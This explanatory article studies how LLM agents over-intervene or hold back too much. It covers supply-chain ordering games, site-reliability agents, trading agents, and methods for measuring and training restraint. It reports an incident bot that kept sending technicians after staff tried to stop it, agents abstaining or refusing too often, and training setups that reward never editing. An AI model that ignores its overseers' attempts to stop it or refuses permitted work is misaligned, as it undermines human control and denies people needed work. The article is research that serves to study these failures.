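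Suppose a shop wants 24 units of a product in stock but has only 14, deliveries take three days, and nothing sells in the meantime. An agent that looks only at the shelf orders the missing 10 units today, tomorrow and the day after, because nothing has arrived yet. When the first delivery brings the stock up to 24, another 20 units are already on their way, so the agent has created a surplus. The supplier receives three large orders and then none, and has to guess what customers are doing. If another agent runs the supplier, its guess will affect the shop's next deliveries.

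### How small changes become large swings

Small changes in what customers buy can grow into large swings in orders further up a supply chain, which is called the bullwhip effect. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s that researchers often use to study this effect. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how much to order from the next company up (the factory decides how much to make). The players can't communicate, only the retailer sees customer demand, and a shipment typically takes two weeks.

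*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) summarises earlier findings on what causes the swings. In 1989 John Sterman showed that human players make the shop's mistake of not fully counting the supply line, the goods they have ordered but not yet received. In 1997 Hau Lee and colleagues identified four other causes: forecasting from recent orders, ordering in batches, rationing during shortages, and changing prices. Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue later removed all four from the game, and the swings remained.

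Forecasting alone is enough to amplify a small change in demand along a supply chain. Suppose that each company keeps four days' expected sales in stock or on order, and raises its daily forecast by a fifth of any unexpected demand. One day customers buy one unit more than expected. The retailer orders one unit to replace it and another 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 units because its forecast has risen, which makes 1.8 extra. Each company up the chain applies the same rule, so the increase grows by a factor of 1.8 at each step. The wholesaler orders 3.24 extra units, the distributor orders 5.8, and the factory makes 10.5. If the additional sale was noise, all four companies have made the funnel operator's mistake of adjusting to a random miss, and they have to shed stock again.

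The usual measure is the bullwhip ratio, the variance of a company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand. A company that passes on customers' orders unchanged has a ratio of 1.

### Ordering nothing, then ordering in bulk

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) put LLM agents in charge of a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier for 12 periods. Customers wanted 9 to 15 units per period, and orders normally took three periods to arrive. Each of three small reasoning models played six games, and in half of them a fire stopped the supplier's production for three periods. Amar compared the models with two scripted rules, a pass-through rule that orders exactly what the customer ordered and a textbook rule that forecasts demand and orders enough to bring stock up to a target.

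| Who places the orders | Retailer's bullwhip ratio (normal / fire) | Supplier's bullwhip ratio (normal / fire) | Decisions to order nothing (normal / fire) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass-through | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.7 / 6.6 | 0% / 6% |
| Textbook rule | 5.8 / 7.1 | 40.9 / 119.8 | 17% / 17% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 / 24.7 | 130.4 / 178.9 | 47% / 39% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 / 8.0 | 52.4 / 110.1 | 15% / 19% |
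| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 / 12.1 | 13.1 / 85.4 | 60% / 52% |

The models' orders at the retailer varied 7 to 25 times as much as customer demand. DeepSeek and Luna caused much of this variation by ordering nothing for a while and then ordering in bulk. A typical series of orders from a Luna retailer was 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12, 0. The distributor therefore saw demand jump between 0 and 24 units while customers kept buying about 12.

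MANGO Arena charges no fixed delivery fee of the kind that justifies waiting and then placing a large order in Scarf's stock rule. Each unit costs the same regardless of order size, and storage costs $1 per unit per period, so ordering in bulk saves nothing.

The number of orders an agent places can be a misleading measure of its restraint. Luna ordered least often of the five, in about half its decisions or fewer, while pass-through ordered nearly every time and disturbed the chain least. When a supplier treats each order as information about demand, ordering nothing can also disturb the chain. Customers hardly suffered, since every model filled at least 94% of their orders in every game. But the swings usually hurt the companies as a group. In five of the six combinations of model and condition, the chain ended with a lower score than under the scripted rules.

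In 7 of its 288 turns, DeepSeek used its whole output allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no answer, which the software treated as an order of zero. These turns are far too few to explain the pattern.

A bigger reservation is that the results were hard to reproduce. Amar reran the games with the same prompts, settings and customer demand for DeepSeek and Luna, but not for GLM. In one game with the fire, the ratio for Luna's supplier was 8.0 the first time and 134.2 the second, although every call succeeded both times. The retailer's ratio changed much less, averaging 10.5 across the three fire games in the first round and 12.1 in the second. The finding that the retailer orders unevenly therefore looks fairly reliable, but the figures for companies further up the chain and any estimate of how the fire affected a particular model do not. Both models still amplified demand more than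 pass-through did at every company in both rounds.

### The same chain, run 30 times

Long and colleagues studied this kind of variation directly. They ran the Beer Game 30 times with identical customer demand and measured how much each company's order in a given week differed between runs. In symbols, if q is the order of company k in week t, they calculated

σ²(k, t) = variance of q across runs.

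The term "agent bullwhip" describes variation in orders between repeated runs that grows from one company to the next, or from one week to the next at the same company. Both happened with Qwen-3 4B, a small open model. The retailer's orders were similar in every run, while the distributor's and the factory's differed widely and became less predictable as the game went on. Early differences changed the companies' stocks and backlogs, which affected later orders.

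The spread persisted even when customers bought exactly four units every week. Passing orders on unchanged would have given the same result in every run, so the agents caused all the differences.

| Model | Average cost of a game | Highest cost in 30 games | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
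| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |

On average, GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% below those of student teams playing the same game, and Qwen's were 77% below. But an owner who looked only at averages would miss that GPT-5 mini's worst game cost more than twice its average.

Asking the model for 10 or even 100 answers each week and using the most common one didn't make the orders steadier. If the variation had come from random word choice alone, voting should have removed most of it. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lack a stable way of managing stock. They overreact to backlogs and neglect goods already on the way, and voting doesn't correct these mistakes because the answers share them.

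Limiting what the agents could do helped more. When Long and colleagues capped total spending at twice total customer demand, Qwen's average cost fell by 22% and its highest cost by 45%. (Elsewhere in the paper, the reduction in average cost from a budget limit is only 3% for this model.) A cap stops panic buying but doesn't improve the agent's judgment, and a cap that is too tight would also prevent a proper response to a real surge in demand.

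Training made the biggest difference. Long and colleagues trained one shared model on all four companies' costs in simulated games, which reduced the average cost to 952 and the highest to 1,353. Training a separate model for each company on that company's costs alone left the chain worse off than no training. An agent that learns only from its own costs has little reason to avoid orders that cause trouble for its supplier.

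Sharing information between companies has helped in several experiments. In *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025), all five models tested produced the bullwhip effect, and information about the other companies cut the amplification by more than half for one of them, Qwen-2.5-72B. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) also found that sharing reduced the swings, and that teams of LLM agents ordered much more steadily than human players even without it. But the agents in MANGO Arena still amplified demand, although they could post public messages and used them mostly to share their orders, stock and forecasts.

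### Stronger models and a storm warning

Joo and colleagues tested four more capable models in a version of the Beer Game. In normal weather, none of them amplified swings in demand, and their bullwhip ratios averaged below 1 at every company. The large swings in MANGO Arena are therefore not typical of all LLM agents. However, the models were not the only difference between the games, because Joo and colleagues also told their agents how customer demand varied and asked them to minimise the cost of the whole chain.

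Steady ordering wasn't always cheap, and the agents had more trouble with a warning about a disruption that might not happen. In this game, a port lies between an overseas factory and an importer. On day 11, every company learns that a typhoon has a 50% chance of closing the port for three days from day 17. On day 15, an update raises the probability to 70% or lowers it to 30%. Joo and colleagues ran each supply chain with and without these warnings, keeping customer demand the same.

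A three-day closure cuts the importer's supply by about 12 units, so a 50% chance of one means an expected shortage of 6 units. Under the best simple rule tested, only the importer added to its target stock, by half the expected shortage. Those three extra units reduced the chain's average cost by about 6, out of a total of several hundred. Adding all six units did not reduce the average cost, because the cost of false alarms cancelled the benefit.

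| Model | Cost in normal weather, compared with a textbook rule | Extra orders when the storm heads for the port (full expected shortage at the importer = 1) | Change in average cost caused by the warnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +4% | 0.9 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | +16% | 1.8 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +44% | 3.3 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +77% | 2.4 | +169 |

Three of the four models ordered far more than the risk justified, and all four chains had higher average costs with the warnings than without them. The increase is clear for the two Claude models but, with only ten series of customer demand, could be chance for the other two. False alarms caused between 44% and 90% of the extra cost. No chain benefited from the warnings on average, even when the port did close.

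Sonnet lost several times as much as simple rules that ordered the same number of extra units during the warning, so the total amount ordered doesn't explain its loss. When it ordered and which companies stocked up also mattered. One reason for the loss is that retailers and wholesalers stocked up too, although the port supplied neither of them directly. Sonnet's wholesaler drew so much from the importer that the importer's backlog tripled. Sonnet also gave the least weight to goods already on the way. At the retailer and the factory, it tended to order more when more was coming, a more extreme form of the shop's mistake.

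### Running a live service

An agent that manages a supply chain should usually place some order, but one that looks after a website or a telephone network should often do nothing. Needless interventions by such agents have already cost companies money. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), an Australian telecommunications firm's incident-management bot repeatedly sent out technicians in error, even after staff tried to stop it.

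*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's work with a no-action baseline. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. The agent looks after a working demonstration website while the test software introduces about sixty faults in an hour, some through faulty code changes and others by interfering with the running system. The software activates the agent every two minutes, and the agent can read alerts and logs, restart programs, undo recent changes or repair code.

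Tian and colleagues count the requests that fail or take longer than 2.5 seconds, and divide that number by the count from a run with the same schedule of faults and no agent. A result of 100% means users were no better or worse off than without an agent. If 240 requests fail or are too slow without an agent and 300 with one, the result is 125%.

One study tested nine ways of organising an LLM agent, each with two models, and a set of scripted rules that used no model. With Kimi K2.5, four of the nine increased degradation to between 124% and 151% of the no-action level. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same four reduced it to between 77% and 94%. Hardly any repairs succeeded with either model. The scripted rules did best, repairing 2.4% of faults while they were active.

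It is tempting to conclude that agents running on Kimi did harm by intervening too much. The number of actions doesn't support this.

| Method | Actions in three runs, Kimi K2.5 | Degradation, Kimi K2.5 | Degradation, GPT-5.6 Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ORBIT | 0 | 92.8% | 98.6% |
| OpsMem | 5 | 124.3% | 77.4% |
| OpenSRE | 30 | 99.7% | 92.5% |
| ReAct | 46 | 86.9% | 100.8% |
| RAG | 68 | 150.5% | 93.5% |
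| Keep-agent | 69 | 92.1% | 84.5% |

ORBIT never changed anything with either model, so it had no effect on users, yet it appeared to reduce degradation by 7% in one set of runs and 1% in the other. OpsMem took five actions in three runs and appeared to increase degradation by 24%. Either one bad configuration change or chance variation between runs could explain that increase. Tian and colleagues recorded only one no-action run for each version of the test, so nobody knows how much the baseline varies.

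The most informative comparison is between RAG and Keep-agent, which use the same prompt and differ only in how they group alerts. With Kimi, they took almost the same number of actions, and nearly half of each method's actions were on services that had no active fault at the time. These actions look like over-intervention, yet one method finished at 150.5% and the other at 92.1%. Either a few particular actions did most of the harm or chance explains much of the difference, and the test can't show which.

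There is better evidence about why repairs failed. Most methods that acted usually chose the right service but applied the wrong remedy. ReAct with Kimi took 46 actions, 44 of them on faults that nobody repaired. In one run, Claude Code identified the affected service but made two useless configuration changes and proposed a patch that the safety rules rejected. It found the right fix, undoing a recent change, two minutes before the test removed the fault, too late to help.

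Some agents also abstained too often. With Kimi, Keep-agent correctly located 34% of faults without acting on them, and ORBIT recognised about three-quarters of the incidents but acted on none of them. As faults accumulated, most agents wrote more reports but took few additional actions.

The test also favours waiting, because each fault disappears on its own after four to twelve minutes. The quickest method's median repair took almost seven minutes, so even a successful repair often saved users only a few minutes of trouble. In shorter runs with five faults that lasted until the end, ReAct repaired half of them, compared with 0.6% in the full test. Tian and colleagues caution that the two kinds of run also differ in other ways, such as how often the agent woke. They used relatively cheap models, and stronger ones might choose better remedies.

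### Traders that make the same mistakes

For an investor, the no-action baseline is to buy and hold. In *LiveOption* (2026), LLM agents traded options alongside a portfolio of shares and did worse than holding the shares alone. Agents told to protect the portfolio gained while prices fell in February and March, then lost those gains because they kept buying short-term protection after the market calmed. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a test on historical prices, agents sold near the bottom of the 2020 crash and bought back late. Some beat an index fund, but a simple trend-following rule earned more than any of them.

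Losses like these fall on the agent's owner. If many agents trade alike, they can also move the price for everyone. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, examine this by splitting each trade into two parts:

a = λG + r.

Here a is the amount the agent buys (or sells, if it is negative), and G is the gap between the share's true value and its price. The corrective part of the trade, λG, is the agent's response to that gap, and λ measures how strong the response is. The non-corrective part, r, is everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend or to the wording of a news story. Some of r may be well reasoned, and a corrective trade can still be too large, so r isn't the same as over-intervention.

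If agents' non-corrective trades are independent, they mostly cancel out in a large market. If they are correlated, they don't. For N agents whose non-corrective trades have variance σ² and an average correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as more agents join, but the second stays the same. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and ρσ² at 0.010. With those figures, the average across 100 agents has a variance of about 0.0101, roughly 48 times what it would be if they acted independently.

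The correlation estimate comes from giving seven models the same 64 trading situations. The non-corrective trades of stronger models resembled one another more than those of weaker models did, though this doesn't mean that stronger models make more of these trades. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so an owner who buys from several suppliers may get less variety than expected. The seven models form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent comparisons would provide.

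In a simulated market for a single stock, more LLM traders kept the price closer to its true value on average, although Ross and colleagues also mention greater instability at the peaks. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite corrected mispricing most aggressively and did best, trading about 1.5 units for every dollar of mispricing and leaving an average error of $1.33. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded about 1.15 units per dollar and left an error of $2.10. The traders had little reason to hold back, because there was little noise, the true value made only two large shifts in 100 rounds, and a gap would last until someone traded.

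The benefit disappeared when every trader received the same false information. Ross and colleagues added eight comments to each round, all claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30% too high. In markets with only LLM traders, the average error rose to five to seven times the level with purely random traders. The share of the models' trades that moved the price towards its true value fell from 100% without the false comments to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Sonnet, the strongest of the three. Each agent was still correcting what it took to be a deviation, but most had the wrong target, and adding more agents increased the error.

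## How to measure restraint

Most of the tests described so far compare a situation that calls for action with one that doesn't. They can catch an agent that patches a bug someone has already fixed, but they can't show how large a deviation has to be before the agent acts. An agent that corrects every misspelling and one that waits for a serious fault could get the same score.

Even a test with only two kinds of case can reveal more than one overall score does. Signal-detection theory, a method from psychology, uses two rates. H is how often the agent acts when it should, and F is how often it acts when it shouldn't. With z as the inverse of the normal distribution function,

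sensitivity = z(H) − z(F), and criterion = −½(z(H) + z(F)).

Sensitivity measures how well an agent distinguishes cases where it should act from cases where it should hold back. The criterion measures which way it leans, with positive values indicating a lean towards holding back. In AgentAbstain, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same paired accuracy. Their sensitivities, calculated from the rates that Liu and colleagues published, are also similar, at about 1.7 for Gemini and 1.5 for Opus. But Gemini's criterion is −0.46, a clear lean towards acting, while Opus's is 0.04, which is almost neutral.

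### A test with graded evidence

One recent test does vary the strength of the case for acting. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked 44 open models 1,880 questions about physical situations, such as whether using a humidifier is wise when a room is very dry. A simple rule scores each action. If v is the room's distance from normal, in steps, and m is the change the tool makes, the score is

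|v| − |v + m|.

A very dry room is at −2 and a humidifier adds 2, so the score is 2. An industrial dehumidifier removes 3, leaving the room at −5, so the score is −3. The right answer is yes whenever the score is above zero. Dong and colleagues compared twelve other tests of when to act and found none that fully grades the evidence this way.

The models approved helpful actions more often than harmful ones, but the size of the benefit made hardly any difference. Among the 21 models with the most reliable results, the median model approved 13 to 17% of actions that would make matters worse and 43 to 52% of those that would improve them, and approval did not rise steadily as the benefit grew.

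Actions with a score of exactly zero are the most relevant to small deviations. All of them overshoot, as when someone who is slightly hot takes an ice bath and ends up slightly cold. The median model approved 40% of these actions, nearly the same share as for helpful actions, but it approved only 8% of actions when nothing was wrong.

The test can't show whether a model would ignore a deviation that isn't worth correcting. Under its rule, acting has no downside, so the right answer is yes for even the smallest improvement, and a model that responds the same way to larger benefits isn't making a mistake. The questions also describe the size of a deviation only with the words "slightly", "very" and "dangerously", and the models answer yes or no without taking any action.

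### The response curve

For a fuller test, the tester could show an agent deviations of many sizes and plot how often it intervenes at each size. In the earlier web-page example, the tester could give the agent a day of records in which the page is consistently x milliseconds slower than its target, then let the agent choose whether to retune the server. The deviation has to be steady, because otherwise an agent that rightly ignores a single noisy reading would look insensitive.

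A curve of this form usually fits such data:

P(x) = γ + (1 − γ − κ) / (1 + e^(−(x − θ)/w)).

Here θ is the threshold and w is how sharp it is. When w is small, the agent switches abruptly from waiting to acting. The floor γ is how often the agent acts even with almost no deviation. The lapse rate κ is how often it fails to act however large the deviation. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) describes these quantities for experiments on human perception and fits a curve to simulated data with 100 trials at each of 19 levels.

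Leaving out the floor and the lapse rate can distort the threshold. Dong and colleagues fitted a curve without them. In 9 of the 21 models, the approval rate never reached 50% at any score, so the thresholds they report for those models are points where only the fitted curve crosses 50%.

The next table gives invented results for one agent, with 100 fresh sessions at each deviation size. Acting takes 20 minutes of an engineer's time in one version of the prompt and 320 minutes in the other.

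| Steady deviation (ms) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interventions, stated cost 20 minutes | 5 | 11 | 39 | 79 | 93 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Interventions, stated cost 320 minutes | 4 | 7 | 24 | 66 | 90 | 95 | 96 | 96 |

The fitted thresholds for the two versions are 9 and 10.5 milliseconds, both with w = 2 and a floor of 4%. Under the drift and harm assumed earlier, the best thresholds would be 12.4 and 24.9 milliseconds. The sixteenfold rise in cost should have doubled the threshold, but the fitted one rose by only a sixth. The ratio between the two thresholds is a better check than their values, because it doesn't depend on how much harm the agent assigns to a slow page.

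Solving the same formula for the length of an intervention gives the value that the agent's behaviour implies. A threshold of 9 would be right if an intervention took up about 5.5 minutes, and one of 10.5 would be right if it took up about 10. The misplaced threshold raises the total time lost by about 22% if an intervention actually takes up 20 minutes, and almost triples it if an intervention takes up 320.

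With a check every half hour, the 4% floor produces about two needless interventions a day, which waste 38 minutes. The misplaced threshold at the lower cost wastes less than a minute and a half a day. A tester should therefore run more trials at or near zero deviation than at any other size of deviation.

### Whether the stated cost has any effect

Many models would probably fail this test, judging by the quiz experiment in which Wang and colleagues varied the penalty for a mistake. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites more mixed results. In one study, large models declined more often as the required confidence rose, but not by the right amount. GPT-4o declined to answer 47% of questions even when it needed to be only 10% sure. In another, models responded much more to a reward for declining than to a penalty for errors. A tester should therefore state the action cost both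 as a penalty for acting and as a reward for waiting.

Changing the stated cost also changes the wording of the prompt, which might alter behaviour by itself. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) deals with a similar problem by replacing the sentence about a cost with an irrelevant one of the same length in some versions. In some of its prompts, the model must give a probability as well as choose between "ACT" and "HOLD". If a model puts the probability of a problem at 5% and acts anyway, its threshold for acting may be wrong even if it judged the evidence well.

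### Rising and falling series

To detect hysteresis, the tester needs an action that stays in force until the agent reverses it, such as moving a website's queries to a backup database. The tester raises the main database's response time from 160 to 240 milliseconds in small steps and then lowers it again. Suppose an agent moves to the backup at 215 milliseconds on the way up and returns at 190 on the way down. At 200 milliseconds, it uses the main database in the rising series and the backup in the falling one. *When Regulation Has Memory* (2026) looks for this kind of separation in a simulated controller and measures the area between the rising and falling curves.

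A slow agent can appear to have hysteresis when it doesn't. If an agent with a single threshold at 200 milliseconds always responds one reading late, and the readings change in steps of 5 milliseconds, it will switch at 205 on the way up and 195 on the way down. With steps of 1 millisecond, that gap shrinks from 10 to 2, whereas a gap between two real thresholds would remain. *Decision-Related Cognitive Signatures from Fast-Slow Dynamics* (2026) gives the same warning for its model of decisions, in which the observed switching points depend partly on how the series is run.

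Language models also react to the record of their own choices. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), models chose between two options ten times in a row with prescribed probabilities and could see their earlier choices. Five of the models switched options from one decision to the next 80 to 99% of the time. When the probabilities were equal, all 48 of Gemma 4's series contained exactly five of each choice, which would happen in only about a quarter of series if the choices were independent.

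Decisions made in the same conversation aren't independent measurements, so each trial for the response curve should start in a fresh session. The tester can check for hysteresis by running the series with and without the record of earlier decisions. If hysteresis appears only with the record, an agent that starts afresh at every check won't show it.

### What each measure misses

Measuring a response curve takes hundreds of trials, so most evaluations use simpler measures. The invented agents in the next table each made 100 checks, 10 of which found a real problem. As in the failing-test example, a needed repair saves 90 minutes and a needless one wastes 30.

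| Agent | Actions | Problems repaired (of 10) | Needless actions (of 90) | Minutes saved, compared with no action | Loss compared with the best policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 10 | −300 | 1,200 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0 | 450 | 450 |
| D | 25 | 10 | 15 | 450 | 450 |
| Never acts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Always acts | 100 | 10 | 90 | −1,800 | 2,700 |

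Counting actions doesn't measure restraint. Agents A and B act equally often, but A is perfect and B is worse than useless, while D acts two and a half times as often as B and does far better. Adding up the size of the actions doesn't work either, because a tiny change can do great damage. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) had agents repair live business software. In 145 attempts, an agent made every necessary repair but failed because it had moved a maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe.

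Reporting the rates of both over-intervention and over-abstention shows whether an agent tends to act too often or too rarely. If the tester reports only over-intervention, B looks better than D. But these rates count every mistake equally. Lin and colleagues point out that two tasks can be equally likely to fail and still differ in how much they need an intervention, since an email to the wrong person is harder to reverse than opening the wrong file.

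Comparing the outcome with the no-action baseline accounts for how much each mistake matters, but it doesn't show whether an agent acts too often or too rarely. C and D save the same number of minutes, although C should act more and D less. The comparison also needs several runs with and without the agent, because chance can make an inactive agent appear to help.

An agent that saves 450 minutes may have done well or badly, depending on what was possible. Measuring its loss relative to the best known policy shows which, but that policy must have the same information as the agent, because any agent would look poor next to a policy that was given advance knowledge of which faults are real. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a test of stock management, uses two reference points. One is a textbook ordering rule that ignores warning signs, and the other is a program that receives the same kinds of observation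 as the agent, simulates about 200 possible futures each week, and takes whichever option is cheapest on average. A good agent could still beat this program, because the program chooses from a short list of options and never pays for extra information, which the agent may do.

### Agents that pass without judgment

A tester should always score both an agent that never acts and one that always acts. Fu and colleagues ran only the first of these. It scored 0 on each of their 20 tasks, so no agent can pass by waiting, while a scripted repair scored 1 on each.

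However, every task contains a real fault, so the test can't show whether an agent would leave a healthy system alone. Fu and colleagues reviewed twelve other software-maintenance benchmarks and found proper no-fault cases in only one, ORCA-bench, which has 884 incidents and 195 healthy controls. Its agents make diagnoses from recorded data and can't change anything. If its score were just how often the agent correctly said whether there was a fault, an agent that always reported one would get 82%.

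Incident-Arena penalises some needless changes by failing a repair if the agent alters a setting outside the permitted list, which happened in 448 of the 1,948 failures. The period after a complete repair also resembles a no-fault case, since the agent has already made all the necessary changes. Agents that then changed nothing more passed 69.6% of the time, compared with 53.0% for those that made further changes. This comparison is only suggestive, because an agent is more likely to keep working if the system still looks unhealthy. Some agents also stopped too soon. In 340 attempts, the agent completed the repair but failed solely because the system had not recovered.

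An agent that always gives the same answer can score surprisingly well when that answer is much more common than the other. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people doing tasks on websites with an AI agent, then trained models to predict when the user would intervene. The agent could use the prediction to decide when to ask for help. Users intervened at about one step in seven, so a model that always predicted no intervention would be right at about six steps in seven.

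| Predictor | Steps predicted correctly | Timing score (maximum 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never predicts that the user will step in | 85.3% | 0 |
| Always predicts that the user will step in | 14.7% | 0.151 |
| GPT-4o | 74.1% | 0.147 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68.1% | 0.293 |
| Gemma 27B, trained on the recordings | 85.3% | 0.303 |

The best trained model is no more accurate than one that never predicts anything. The timing score, which penalizes a false alarm more the earlier it comes before the user steps in, does distinguish between the two. But it also ranks GPT-4o slightly below a program that would interrupt the user at every step. Each measure, used alone, makes one of these trivial predictors look better than it is.

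The data also lack the equivalent of no-fault cases, because Guo and colleagues left out users who rarely stepped in, whose recordings contained no interventions to predict. For those users, the right decision was nearly always to carry on. What users did also may not be what the task needed. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), people who judged when someone should interrupt an agent agreed poorly with one another. Measured consequences, where available, are a safer standard than people's judgments.

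### Missing answers, few runs and leading prompts

A failed call can look like restraint. When Dong and colleagues ran their models on other benchmarks, they counted any reply without a readable answer as a decision not to act. On one benchmark, 12.5% of one Mistral model's replies were counted this way. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) instead counts empty and truncated replies as errors. This keeps an agent from getting credit for a crash, but it still mixes technical failures with bad judgment. The clearest solution is to report technical failures as a separate category.

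Measuring rare mistakes takes many trials. If an agent never acts in 100 trials with no deviation, its true rate of needless action could still be about 3%. With a check every half hour, that would mean more than one needless intervention a day. Ruling out a rate above 0.3% takes about 1,000 trials without a mistake. Liu and colleagues ran each task only once per model.

Running the same tasks more times doesn't always make results much more precise. In Incident-Arena, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of attempts (95% interval 43 to 74%) and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54% (39 to 69%). These intervals reflect how much results vary among only 20 tasks, so adding new tasks would probably narrow them more than the extra trials Fu and colleagues suggest.

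The prompt can also give away the answer. Telling a coding agent to change nothing if the bug is gone reveals what the tester is looking for, so a test should include neutral wording as well. The form of the question matters too. Dong and colleagues also asked the reverse question, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant acting. Four of the 16 models they tested answered mostly "no" to both versions, so much of these models' apparent caution was a tendency to answer "no".

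## How to train restraint

Developers usually train coding agents on tasks that require a change. *FrogNano* (2026) describes training a small coding agent this way. A language model writes each task as a problem description with a reference patch and hidden tests. The task enters training only if the tests fail on the original code and pass with the patch. This check ensures that the task is solvable and that a program can grade the result, but it also means that leaving the code alone is always the wrong answer.

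Reinforcement learning then discourages inaction. In a common version, the model attempts each task several times, and an attempt scores 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. Training makes an attempt more or less likely according to its score minus the average for that task. If three of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.375. A passing attempt gets +0.625, and one that changed nothing gets −0.375, the same as a failed patch. Inaction never scores above the average, so the model learns to avoid it whenever another attempt passes.

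Grading penalizes needless edits much less. FrogNano's grading includes tests that the original code already passed, so it catches edits that break something. But an agent that fixes the bug and also tidies three unrelated functions scores as well as one that only fixes the bug.

### Tasks where the right answer is no change

The obvious remedy is to add training tasks where the correct patch is empty. Microsoft did this for GitHub Copilot's inline suggestions, which propose the next edit as a programmer types. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by the company's AI and VS Code teams, gives "earn each intervention" as a design principle and notes that a correct edit can still be unwanted, so the best response is sometimes no edit. Fixing the misspelled log message would be a correct but unwanted edit.

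The model first learned by imitating 17,454 examples, 45% of which contained no edit. During reinforcement learning, 20.9% of the 65,914 tasks required no edit. On those tasks, an empty response scored 1 and any edit scored 0. On the others, an empty response could still pass if a second language model judged that holding back was reasonable. The threshold was 0.5 out of 1, compared with 0.8 for an edit. Microsoft's team found that models did better with real users when training was lenient towards abstention in ambiguous cases.

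The mix of training examples strongly affects how much a model edits. The team's existing data contained too few responses with several edits, and early models usually stopped after one, although their output format allowed more. Changing the mix fixed this.

The share of tasks that need no change affects how well an agent scores by always editing, never editing, or editing only when there is a bug. Suppose that an agent scores 1 for fixing a bug or for correctly making no change, and that it can fix 40% of real bugs. If a share q of the tasks needs no change, an agent that always edits scores 0.4(1 − q) on average, and one that never edits scores q. An agent that always judges correctly whether there is a bug, and edits only when there is one, scores q + 0.4(1 − q).

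| Share of no-change tasks | Always edits | Never edits | Checks first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 45% | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

If every training task requires an edit, the agent gains nothing by checking whether one is needed. If 45% of tasks require no change, an agent that hasn't yet learned to check does twice as well by never editing as by always editing, so it may learn never to edit. Hard bugs increase this risk. If the agent can fix only a tenth of the bugs, never editing beats always editing once no-change tasks exceed 9% of the total.

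An agent can also learn the wrong threshold from equal scores. In the earlier example of the failing test, the agent should write a patch when a bug is more than 25% likely. If correctly patching and correctly declining both score 1, and the agent's patches always work, it learns to patch only when a bug is more than 50% likely.

In a test with Copilot users, the final model and its new editor settings reduced dismissed suggestions by 10% compared with the previous system, but the reduction was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The previous system's main model had also trained on no-edit examples, so the test doesn't show how much those examples helped. A suggestion is also a mild intervention, because the programmer can ignore it.

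To check for over-abstention, the team replays situations in which users accepted or rejected an earlier suggestion and counts how often a new model makes no suggestion in each group. A model with better judgment abstains mainly where users had rejected the suggestion, while one that is just less likely to make suggestions abstains in both groups.

To learn restraint, an agent needs a clear reward as well as the option to do nothing. *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that maintains a collection of skills for an agent. At each step, the model can create, update, merge or prune skills, or do nothing. Without the option to do nothing, its score on a spreadsheet benchmark fell from 27.5% to 22%, because forced edits added noise. Without a part of the reward called the rollback reward, the score fell to 17% and the model did nothing most of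 the time. The paper links this passivity to weak credit assignment, meaning that the training signal didn't clearly show which edits had helped.

In one experiment, training reduced needless work with little loss of success. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, to stop once it had finished a coding task, using only the output of the agent's own tests as a guide. Versions trained with different random seeds cut costs by 28 to 33% over 256 tasks, while the share of tasks solved changed by between −3.1 and +1.2 percentage points. On average, that share fell by 0.3 points on 178 of the tasks and by 3.3 points on the other 78, which came from codebases new to the model. These agents learned to stop after a successful repair, which is easier than recognising that no repair is worth starting.

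### Charging for every action

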